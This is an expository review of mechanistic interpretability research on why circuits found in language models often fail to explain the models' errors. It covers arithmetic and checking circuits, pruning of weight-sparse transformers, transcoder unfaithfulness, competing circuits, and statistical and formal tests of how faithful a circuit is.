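Some errors can arise without a faulty component working against a good one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Their main model, Llama3-8B, represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer in one step.

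A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network raise the answer's score. With everything else mean-ablated, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLP layers were enough for high faithfulness.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a narrow rule. One neuron becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an answer is divisible by five or when the two numbers are equal. No single rule determines the answer, but many small contributions usually add up to the right number. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts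 where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts.

Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right. To explain its errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it answered wrongly. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's score was slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong. The researchers had first suspected that too few rules applied to those prompts, but they had more matching neurons on average than the prompts it got right. The model appears to use the same rules whether it succeeds or fails, and to fail when they support the right answer too weakly.

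This explanation is plausible but thinly supported. The difference was small and concerned only support for the right answer. A model errs when another number scores higher, so the rules that favour that number matter just as much. The circuit may also leave out neurons that act mainly on errors, because Nikankin and colleagues searched for it using only prompts the model got right. They did not use the neurons' contributions to predict failures on new prompts, and calculating support for the right answer requires already knowing that answer.

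Nikankin and colleagues did not attempt a repair. They suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture, because adjusting activations in a trained model would leave it with the same collection of rules. The head-strengthening method from the parentheses study gives this some support, since it raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by only 0.1 to 6 points, depending on the operation. But it raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, so even a poor set of rules may have some unused capacity.

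### Checking sums: a test of the wrong property

The clearest prediction of failure comes from *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models check arithmetic. The study gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters a short word problem and a worked solution, such as "Jane has 5 + 8 = 13 apples. So, she has 13 apples in total," and asked whether the reasoning was valid. In some versions the sum was wrong ("5 + 8 = 16"), and in others the final answer was wrong ("she has 16 apples").

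The models detected most of these errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues used EAP to find circuits for this behaviour, again using only prompts that the models classified correctly. The circuits contained "consistency heads", which attend strongly from a digit of the final answer to the matching digit of the sum when the two agree. These heads compare the numbers written in the solution and do not check whether five and eight make thirteen.

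If the models rely on these heads, they should miss an error that appears in both the equation and the stated answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. So, she has 16 apples in total." Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this, and accuracy fell sharply in all four models. A model got credit only if it caught the error and also accepted the correct version of the same solution.

| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong final answer only | Same error in both |
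|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known errors, because researchers used the mechanism to identify a specific kind of input that was missing from the data used to find the circuit. It also shows that researchers can learn how a model will fail from a circuit found only on correct answers, if they work out what the circuit's parts compute.

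Bertolazzi and colleagues then linked the heads to the failure. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the same error in both places and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where the two numbers disagreed. The model then caught many more of the errors, but changing six other heads did not have this effect. However, they had to multiply the substituted patterns by 3.1, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict but is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at normal strength.

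All four models can do the sums themselves with 100% accuracy, but they seem to check for errors before the correct sum is available. The checking happens in the middle layers, whereas probes could read the correct sum mainly in later layers. Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which a probe had substantial success in the middle layers, and it was also the best at catching matching errors. This fits the explanation, though it is evidence from only one model.

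Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to close the gap by copying Qwen-2.5-1.5B's internal state from layer 22, where the sum is readable, into layer 1. They report that performance on matching errors improved by around 81%, apparently meaning percentage points, since they describe the gap as effectively closed. Accuracy on solutions where only the sum was wrong did not fall markedly. The approach also worked well in Phi-3-Mini and the other Qwen model, but helped Llama only modestly. They did not test whether the change harmed unrelated abilities.

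These models have the information needed to catch the error, but it becomes available too late to be used in the check. The consistency heads check whether the numbers agree in the same way on every solution, so their result is wrong whenever the numbers agree in an incorrect solution or disagree in a correct one.

### Multiplication: no mechanism to find

Strengthening and rerouting both depend on the network having learned something useful, and *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a case where it has not. A middle digit of a long product depends on many pairs of digits from the two numbers, as well as on carries. Transformers did not learn these long-range dependencies through standard training, but one did through implicit chain-of-thought, which starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. The paper explains how that transformer computes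 the dependencies.

This comparison is useful because it is hard to show directly that a mechanism is missing, since a search can fail for other reasons. Strengthening heads did not work for GPT-2 small on four parentheses, even though one of its heads usually picks the right token. The same treatment left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition and subtraction, which is consistent with its having no method for them but does not prove it. With a second network that has the mechanism, researchers at least know what to look for in the first.

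The reason ordinary training fails is disputed. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the digits in a single line. If the products of digit pairs are laid out on a grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. On that view, the failure comes from how the problem is presented to the transformer, and training it to track distant digits does not address the cause.

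A network without a multiplication mechanism still produces digits when asked to multiply, and a circuit might explain why it produces those digits. For instance, the circuit might show that the network uses simple rules to get the first and last digits right and guesses those in between. Such a circuit could be faithful, but strengthening part of it would not make the network multiply correctly.

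### What a successful repair shows

A successful repair does not by itself prove that researchers have found the cause of an error, but *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to defining the cause by the repair. It defines an error circuit as a set of components whose removal corrects a model's mistakes while leaving its right answers mostly intact. This reverses the usual approach of ablating everything outside the circuit.

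Liu and colleagues collected ten recurring types of failure on school-level word problems, five each from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each type, they searched for rows of the MLP weight matrices whose removal would make the model answer correctly. Removing 0.26–0.74% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%. In a control on four of the types, they ran the same optimisation from random sets of rows of equal size. Average accuracy stayed between 0 and 13.5%, so the choice of rows matters.

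However, the search directly rewarded right answers, and the reported accuracies include the problems used in the search. Reworded problems are a better test. Removing the same rows raised accuracy on them in all ten cases, by an average of 46 percentage points in Llama but only 15 in Qwen. For example, on problems that ask for an average without the lowest value, removing the rows raised Qwen's accuracy from 4% to 94% with the original wording, but only from 3% to 16% with the new wording. Much of that repair therefore seems tied to the original wording.

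Liu and colleagues also retrained just the selected rows instead of removing them. For the circuits specific to one type of failure, this changed average scores on eight other benchmarks by at most 1.25 points. This is useful for fixing a model, but Liu and colleagues do not say what the rows compute, so we cannot tell from the circuit whether a new kind of problem will trigger the same failure.

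A repair can also work almost by definition if it directly raises the right answer's score. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied factual questions that models answer wrongly although the right answer is readable in their intermediate layers. They raised the final score of the answer's first token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this made that token rank first in the majority of failures. But they had to know the right answer to raise its score, and most of the full answers were still wrong. Ruscio and Thompson say that such edits do not identify the error's earlier cause.

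A failure that patching can locate may still be hard to fix. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examined cases where rewording a problem without changing its meaning made a model fail. Patching recovered 71.7% of the failures in Llama-3-8B, 5.0% in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Targeted repairs recovered only 12.2% in Llama and 5 to 7% in the other two. An internal measure called the Cascading Amplification Index weakly predicted which inputs would fail. Given one input that fails and one that does not, it scores the failing one higher at most 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

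## Could other circuits pass the same tests?

Other circuits could often pass the same tests. A search can assemble a circuit that does a task using a different method from the full model's, and two searches on the same model can return circuits that score equally well but share few edges. A good score therefore does not show that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. For an imperfect model, the risk of finding a different mechanism is greater when the search rewards right answers, because the model's own mechanism sometimes produces wrong ones and the network usually contains many combinations of parts that would produce right ones.

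### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

Some of the clearest evidence of invented circuits comes from models designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. The circuits are much finer-grained than sets of attention heads. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

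To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues attach an on/off switch to every node and fix each switched-off node at its average value over the training data. Gradient descent then sets the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. Their 20 tasks are choices between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall training loss. The sparse model's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

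Gao and colleagues also checked that ablating only the circuit's nodes badly damages performance. Their best evidence comes from predicting the model's mistakes. One circuit determines whether a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and comparing the average with a threshold. If the full model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. These results give good reason to think that the full model uses the same flawed mechanism as this particular circuit.

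The search gives no such assurance. Its loss rewards the right answer rather than the model's answer, so any small set of nodes that does the task counts as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

### Circuits that exist only after pruning

In February 2026 a researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated this work with models trained on short stories. The weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits, so the main result mostly held up. The researcher then tested whether the circuits matched what the full models were doing, and found several ways they did not.

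One test used a task that no model would have learned. In the ordinary version, the model must predict "he" or "she" after a phrase like "when Rita ran home,". In the altered version, the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so a larger circuit is some evidence of a false result. But a circuit of 30 nodes is still small enough that a researcher could mistake it for a real finding, even though the full model does not behave this way.

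This is possible because choosing what to delete is a kind of training. If a thousand parts can each be kept or deleted, there are $2^{1000}$ possible choices, and each deletion changes the inputs of the nodes that remain. The search can pick deletions whose side effects add up to the target output.

Pruning can also change the roles of the remaining nodes. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned circuit. Another separated questions from statements after pruning, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that determine where this head attends, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept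 only channels that respond to names and hardly at all to other words. An explanation based on this circuit would miss the full model's selective attention to the name.

Repeated pruning runs produced different circuits with different behaviour. The researcher used a simplified form of IOI in which the model completes a sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", the pronoun that matches the first name. The two names had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong pronoun. The full model gives the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it cannot be relying on that rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and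 many of these produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Unlike the IOI circuits in earlier sections, which often succeeded where the model fails, these circuits fail on prompts that the model handles well.

All of these circuits came from zero ablation, which the researcher chose because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but matching a pronoun to a name would have required around 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether weight-sparse training is a good idea.

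### How rescaling helps a small circuit

Layer normalisation is part of the explanation. It rescales the network's running state to a standard size before a component reads it. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the rest of the network adds 24 in a perpendicular direction. The state then has length $\sqrt{10^2 + 24^2} = 26$, so after rescaling to length 1, its component towards the right answer is 10/26, or about 0.38. If we keep only one of the ten nodes and set everything else to zero, the state has length 1 and its component towards the right answer is 1, which is higher than in the whole model.

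One way to prevent this is to record the scaling factors from the full model and use them in the circuit. In the example, the lone node would then contribute only 1/26, or about 0.04. In the researcher's experiments, this change made circuits much larger at the same task loss. The circuits also handled same-gender prompts better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so rescaling cannot be the only problem.

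### Ablating every combination of the other parts

A more general remedy changes what happens outside the circuit. The usual test switches off all the other parts at once, so a search needs to find only one set of deletions that works. If those parts are truly unneeded, it should not matter which of them are off. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, an earlier method from some of the people behind the work described below, makes this a requirement: as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines it, a part is unimportant on an input if removing it fully, partly or together with any other unimportant parts leaves the output the same. For a circuit $C$ inside a model $M$, this becomes

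$$M_S(x) \approx M(x) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } C \subseteq S \subseteq M$$

where $M_S$ is the model with only the parts in $S$ left on. Ordinary faithfulness checks only the case $S = C$.

In the toy model from earlier sections, the component worth 0.6 had a faithfulness score of exactly 1 and passed two tests of completeness, although it explained none of the errors. It fails this test, because switching the interfering part back on beside it gives a logit difference of −0.4 on the eight inputs the model gets right. The circuit made of the 1.4 component and the interfering part does better, giving the model's answer on all ten inputs whether the only other part, the 0.6 component, is on or off. The test is useful for an imperfect model because a circuit that leaves out a part working against the right answer will usually fail when the test restores that part.

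No one can check every combination in a large network, so researchers have to sample, and random sampling can miss rare failures. If a circuit fails for only one on/off pattern of 20 outside parts, a random draw will find that pattern about once in a million tries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the ablations that do the most damage. Its method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, estimates which pieces matter on each input, and trains the pieces so that the network's output is preserved even under these adversarial ablations. The search also needs limits, because a search that could pick a different pattern for every input could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. One solution is to use a single pattern for a whole batch of inputs.

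Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces they found in attention layers span several heads, which suggests that a circuit made of whole heads may divide the computation in the wrong places. But the model is small, and the method has to decompose all of its weights before anyone can look for a circuit.

### Learned stand-ins for a layer

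Some methods replace parts of the network before they look for a circuit. A transcoder, for example, is a separate network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Circuits made of these features are easier to read, but they describe the replacement, which may reach the same output as the original network by different steps.

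Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The layer to be explained computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer in one go. Using one feature in place of three reduced the penalty for active features. The outputs were still right, but the layer itself treats this input like any other.

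Comparing how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs shows the difference. In the real layer, the first output depends only on the first number, but with the memorised feature it also depends on the second and third. When Olah added a penalty for such mismatches, the memorised feature disappeared. He calls the result very preliminary, and notes that transcoders have limited room to depart from the real computation because each has to match the real network after a single layer.

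Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers at once, leave more room for a different circuit to pass the same tests. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical network with a known mechanism and finds that these transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. The usual penalties for active features can encourage this. There is preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. If a model's mistake arises at an intermediate step, an explanation that omits that step cannot locate the mistake.

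### Two IOI circuits with almost no edges in common

Even a search limited to the network's own parts may turn up many acceptable circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for these alternatives. They learned a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small, replacing everything outside the mask with zeros, and then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier results.

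For IOI, two subgraphs with 1,158 and 1,289 edges both chose the correct name every time. They share 96 edges, 4.1% of all the edges in either. This overlap is very small, though roughly double the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other tasks, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5 to 11%, and each subgraph was at least 91% accurate.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The IOI subgraphs had about 930 edges each, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them, which the researchers take as evidence that there is no common core. Those 11 edges could also be read as a common core, since 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the model gets more than 90% of IOI sentences right using only those 11.

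From these 11 edges they extracted a path of three, which is right 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. The path runs from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head, then to the output. That head is one of the two negative name movers Wang and colleagues had found, which lower the score of the correct name in the full model. The head can do the task alone, probably because it attends equally to every word when it lacks its usual query and key inputs. It then lowers the score of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, so "Mary" scores higher. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the path is part of GPT-2 small but does IOI in a way the full model does not, much like the pruned pronoun circuit.

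None of the three edges is essential, since removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, the search failed on IOI as a whole, but it succeeded when they ran it separately on sentences that name the recipient first and sentences that name the subject first.

### Scoring by right answers widens the choice

These subgraphs passed a loose test. Chen and colleagues rewarded the correct name on sentences that GPT-2 small gets right, so a subgraph could leave out everything that causes the model's errors without lowering its score.

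In the toy model, this increases the number of candidate circuits. The model's three components can form seven circuits, three of which give the correct answer on every input: the 0.6 component, the 1.4 component, and the two together. The first two share no components, and none of the three reproduces any of the model's errors. Only two circuits match the model's answer on all ten inputs, and both contain the 1.4 component and the interfering component.

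Chen and colleagues found evidence of the same effect in GPT-2 small. They ran Edge Pruning from several random starts with two objectives, one that rewards the right answer and one that rewards matching the full model's probabilities (measured by KL divergence).

| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges found in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Right answer | 6.4% | 35 |
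| IOI | Full model's output | 34.0% | 226 |
| Docstring | Right answer | 10.9% | 329 |
| Docstring | Full model's output | 34.4% | 1,570 |

They suggest that matching the whole output keeps edges that have little to do with the task and so makes the method look more stable than it is. That may be partly true, but the full output is the right target if the aim is to explain what an imperfect model does, and fewer circuits can meet this stricter target. Even so, an overlap of 34% is far too low to show that the circuit is unique.

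Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, many different circuits must exist. If each edge adds its own contribution to the output, the number of possible sets of edges grows so fast with the number of edges that some very different sets have almost the same total. Such sets give the same answer as long as the model's margin is larger than the difference between their totals. Rival circuits are therefore most likely to give different answers on inputs with narrow margins. Errors often have narrow margins, so leaving errors out of a test removes some of the most informative inputs.

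### Counting every explanation in a tiny network

In a large model, nobody can list all the circuits that would pass a test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed them for networks small enough to search completely. In one network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that gave the right output on every input. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, where an interpretation is a way of assigning logical operations to a circuit's neurons that fits their activity. That makes about 45,500 explanations of one function, and larger networks allowed more.

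XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit with a yes-or-no output can behave in only 16 ways, and many circuits are bound to behave alike. A task with more inputs would separate more of them, but adding inputs does not always single out one circuit. In later experiments on a similar network, the circuit that performed best on noisy inputs was not the one that performed best on inputs far outside the normal range. Circuits also differed more from one another when the network followed the ideal rule only at the four standard inputs. An imperfect network can therefore have circuits that agree on every standard input and differ widely on others.

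It is a further question whether a model runs one algorithm or several that fit equally well, and a later section takes it up.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

A circuit can be faithful and still combine mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs. In their 2026 study of circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads which object is in each box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither task's circuit explained the other task. The addition circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding but 0.12 on addition.

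They then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. One cannot tell from the scores that the circuit combines two mechanisms.

The researchers knew that this data contained two tasks. To see whether the same thing happens within a single task, they wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on the other variants. A circuit counted as transferring to another variant if it scored at least as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

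| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap.

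Rai and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by which edges matter for each one and finding a circuit for every group. This could help with errors in particular, because a mechanism that causes mistakes on a few inputs has little influence on scores averaged over a whole dataset but could stand out in a group of its own. Rai and colleagues did not try this, and they treat their groups as hypotheses that need testing.

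### Variation between runs

Small changes to a search can also change the circuit it finds. Chen and colleagues varied only the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads in each layer, which should not affect the result. The IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run. EAP returned different circuits when they changed the names in the sentences.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated several sources of variation. One is the choice of examples. They drew four sets of 1,000 sentences from the same collection and compared the circuits that EAP-IG found on each. They then tried to make the results more stable by changing how the method scores an edge. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step of its blend the same weight, even if the edge's value hardly moves in some steps and jumps in others. The new method,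 CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the value moves in that step. For a single number on an edge, the CEAP score is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

where $a_k$ is the edge's value after step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient there. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much between samples as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

Even with better scoring, circuits still depended on wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in a subject–verb agreement task. In GPT-2 small, the sentence forms fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many edges within a group and almost none between groups. They doubt that a complete circuit for a task is attainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but it pushed the model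 towards singular verbs instead. In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, different phrasings still led to different circuits. These circuits overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

Wu and colleagues think the variation in faithfulness between individual sentences is mostly harmless. On one sentence, the score was off by 0.27 with 31 edges and by about 80 with a larger circuit. Such extreme scores, which Miller and colleagues had also found, mostly come from dividing by a preference close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on these sentences.

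### Do different circuits compute different things?

Two circuits can share few edges and still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence like "A B C D" and later "A B C" and should continue with "D". The paper divides the tokens into four bands by how common they are in the training data and adds a fifth, mixed set. Running ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

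Circuits found on one band worked about as well on the others, even though those for rare tokens were larger and each band had edges of its own. The edges common to most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal values between bands also made little difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different parts of the models, and the same tests found separate mechanisms. This makes the finding of a single mechanism for copying credible, though copying is a simple task. The transfer tests also compared accuracy, so two circuits that pass them as interchangeable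 could still make different mistakes.

The results of Rai and colleagues suggest the opposite for some tasks. The two studies are compatible, because the computation may depend on the structure of the sentence but not on how common the words are. Comparing lists of edges is a poor way to tell whether the computation has changed. Running each circuit on the other's inputs is more informative, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Researchers should also run the circuit with only those edges. Keeping every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, as many studies do, can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hides the differences between circuits.

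Chen and colleagues write that the mechanisms are still "meaningful and causally relevant", since changing them changes what the model does, but that each is one of several possible accounts. Méloux and colleagues likewise ask whether an explanation has to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is a reasonable defence for many uses. The bracket-counting circuit was useful because it predicted new mistakes, whether or not another circuit would have predicted them too. The defence is weaker for the pronoun circuits that chose the opposite of the second name, because they made false predictions about the model as soon as the inputs changed.

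### Testing a circuit against random ones

An early attempt to put such judgements on a statistical footing came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to have the higher score on the task.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remainder's score should carry no information about the full model's score.
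- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The equivalence test rejects some circuits that would pass a comparison of averages. In the toy model, the 0.6 component has the same average logit difference as the full model, but it fails the test because its score is lower on eight of the ten inputs. However, the test doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a circuit whose scores were far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass.

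Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six published circuits. The two from transformers compiled from known programs passed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and the circuit for completing date ranges, both from GPT-2 small, failed every test. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the date circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

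Shi and colleagues also devised easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and removing it did more damage than removing random sets of the same size. But when the removed parts were replaced with values from another sentence, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

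Beating random circuits rules out luck, but it is a weak test for a circuit that an optimiser has selected from an enormous number of candidates. The two IOI subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found would probably both pass, so the test would give no reason to prefer either.

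## What can be proved about a circuit's agreement with its model?

Every test described so far runs a circuit on a sample of inputs with a sample of substitute values, so a circuit can pass and still differ from its model on an untested input. For small networks, researchers can now prove that a circuit stays close to its model on all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. These proofs compare the circuit's output with the model's, so they hold however often the model is wrong. Whether they also guarantee that the circuit makes the same mistakes depends on how much higher the model scores its wrong answers than the alternatives.

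### Agreement over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit input-robust if

$$\big\| f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_M(z) \big\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Here $f_M(z)$ is the model's output on input $z$, $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ is the circuit's output with everything outside the circuit fixed at the values $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The region $Z$ surrounds a few chosen inputs. For an image, it contains every version whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. The condition must hold even for the worst input in the region, so errors cannot cancel out as they can in an average.

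Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier to check a claim about infinitely many images. The verifier calculates upper and lower limits on each neuron's value over the whole region and carries those limits forward to the output. If the output limits are tight enough, the claim is proved. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and calculates tighter limits for each.

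Verifiers normally check one network at a time, for example to show that no small change to an image alters its label. Hadad and colleagues get round this by joining the model and the circuit into a single larger network, which they call a siamese encoding:

1. They make a copy of the model and fix every part outside the circuit at its substitute value.
2. They feed the same input to the original and the copy.
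3. They treat the pair as one network that outputs both sets of scores.
4. They ask the verifier whether any input in the region makes the two sets differ by more than $\delta$.

The search itself works like ACDC, except that a removal becomes permanent only if the remaining circuit passes this check.

### Agreement over a range of substitute values

The same approach can cover the choice of ablation, which often changes a circuit's faithfulness score. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen input $x$,

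$$\big\| f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_M(x) \big\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in H(Z)$$

where $H(Z)$ contains all the values that the parts outside the circuit take when the full model runs on inputs from $Z$. The two halves of the joined network now receive different inputs. The full model runs on $z$, and its values for the parts outside the circuit feed into the copy, which runs on $x$. The verifier lets $z$ range over the region while $x$ stays fixed.

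How much this proves depends on the region $Z$. In the experiments, $Z$ consisted of slightly altered versions of $x$, so the substituted values still carried most of the information about the current image. This ablation is much weaker than the one in IOI, which used values from another sentence. If $Z$ contained only $x$, every part outside the circuit would keep its ordinary value, and even an empty circuit would match the model perfectly. Similarly, in one run on handwritten digits, the search removed every component and still satisfied its condition. Hadad and colleagues call this result vacuous and left it out of their figures. The definition allows a much wider region, but the verifier would then have more to prove.

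### When a close match guarantees the same answer

A bound on the gap between circuit and model does not always mean that they choose the same answer. With two possible answers, let $D_M(x)$ be the model's logit difference and $D_C(x)$ the circuit's, and suppose that a proof shows

$$|D_C(x) - D_M(x)| \le d$$

throughout a region. If $D_M(x) > d$, then $D_C(x) \ge D_M(x) - d > 0$, so both favour the first answer. If $D_M(x) < -d$, both favour the second for the same reason. The circuit and the model therefore agree wherever the model's margin, $|D_M(x)|$, exceeds $d$. If the proof instead bounds each logit separately by $\delta$, the two errors can add up, so $d = 2\delta$.

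This derivation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the guarantee is the same for a model's mistakes as for its correct answers when their margins are equal. Suppose $d = 0.5$. If the model's margin for a wrong answer over the right one is 0.8, the circuit's margin is between 0.3 and 1.3, so the circuit makes the same mistake. If the model's margin is only 0.2, the circuit's is between $-0.3$ and 0.7, so the circuit could give either answer and still be within the tolerance.

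This gives a lower limit on error agreement over the inputs in the region:

$$A_{\text{err}} \ge \Pr\big[\, |D_M(x)| > d \;\big|\; M(x) \ne r(x) \,\big]$$

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 inputs in the region, 900 of them correctly, and $d$ is again 0.5. The margin exceeds 0.5 on 850 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The proof guarantees agreement on 88% of all inputs and 94% of the right answers, but only 30% of the errors. The circuit could give the right answer on the other 70 errors and still meet the tolerance everywhere. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found a gap on IOI even between right and wrong answers with similar margins, so narrow margins are not the only reason circuits fail to reproduce a model's errors.

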